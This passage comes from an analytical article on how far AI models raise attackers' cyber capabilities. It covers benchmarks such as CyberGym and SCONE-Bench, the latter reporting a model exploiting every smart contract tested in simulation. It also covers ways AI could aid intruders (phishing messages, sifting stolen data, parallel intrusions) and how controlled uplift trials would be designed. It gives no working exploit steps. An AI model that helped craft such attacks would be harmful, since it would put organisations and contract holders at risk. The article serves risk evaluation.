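Even the PHP2Shell campaign depended partly on configuration. The attacker found thousands of firewalls on the open internet, and Palo Alto Networks warned that an exposed management page carried the greatest risk. A firewall with the same memory error but no exposed page would have been much harder to reach. After gaining root, the intruder went after credentials and Active Directory, a system many organizations use to manage accounts. Those steps gave access to the victim's internal network but would have earned no points on CyberGym.

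AI can already do very well at some other kinds of attack. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench contains 405 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on the Ethereum blockchain, all of which criminals exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model has to find the flaw in each contract and exploit it in a simulation, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every contract tested. The attacks were public, so the model may have learned about some of them in training. Still, a successful attack on such a contract can move money directly, without taking over a computer first.

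AI doesn't necessarily add most where intruders are already most successful. An attacker who can buy a working password for very little gains little from a cheaper exploit. AI could help that attacker more by sorting through stolen data, writing convincing messages to employees or running many intrusions at once. Cheaper exploits may matter more to groups that already have skilled exploit developers, because these groups attack well-defended targets where passwords and old flaws often fail.

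A crash-based score is therefore more informative about some attackers than others. It covers an early part of what a group does to break into phones, browsers or firewalls through new memory errors, but it provides almost no information about a gang that enters through an unpatched WordPress plugin or an employee's reused password.

### People with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift would be a controlled trial. Researchers would randomly assign people to attack the same systems either with an AI model or with only ordinary tools such as search engines, then compare how many succeeded and how long they took. A useful trial would need both novices and experts, because the model might affect them differently. A novice might gain a lot from being told what to try next, or might be unable to tell when the model was wrong, while an expert might mainly save time.

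Trials like this seem to be rare in cybersecurity, at least compared with tests in which a model works alone. They are expensive, because skilled participants' time costs far more than an agent's, and models can improve considerably before researchers publish the results. A trial with public models would also measure the effect of their safeguards, while one with unrestricted models would be closer to testing what a well-resourced attacker could have.

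The existing comparisons with people suggest that AI saves a lot of time for those who could already do the work, but they provide much less evidence about how far it would take someone who couldn't. AISI's 20 hours is an estimate of how long an expert would take on a cyber range, and nobody in the comparison attacked the range with a model's help. XBOW's six-day Chrome chain is also compared only with an estimate of how long the work would take unaided.
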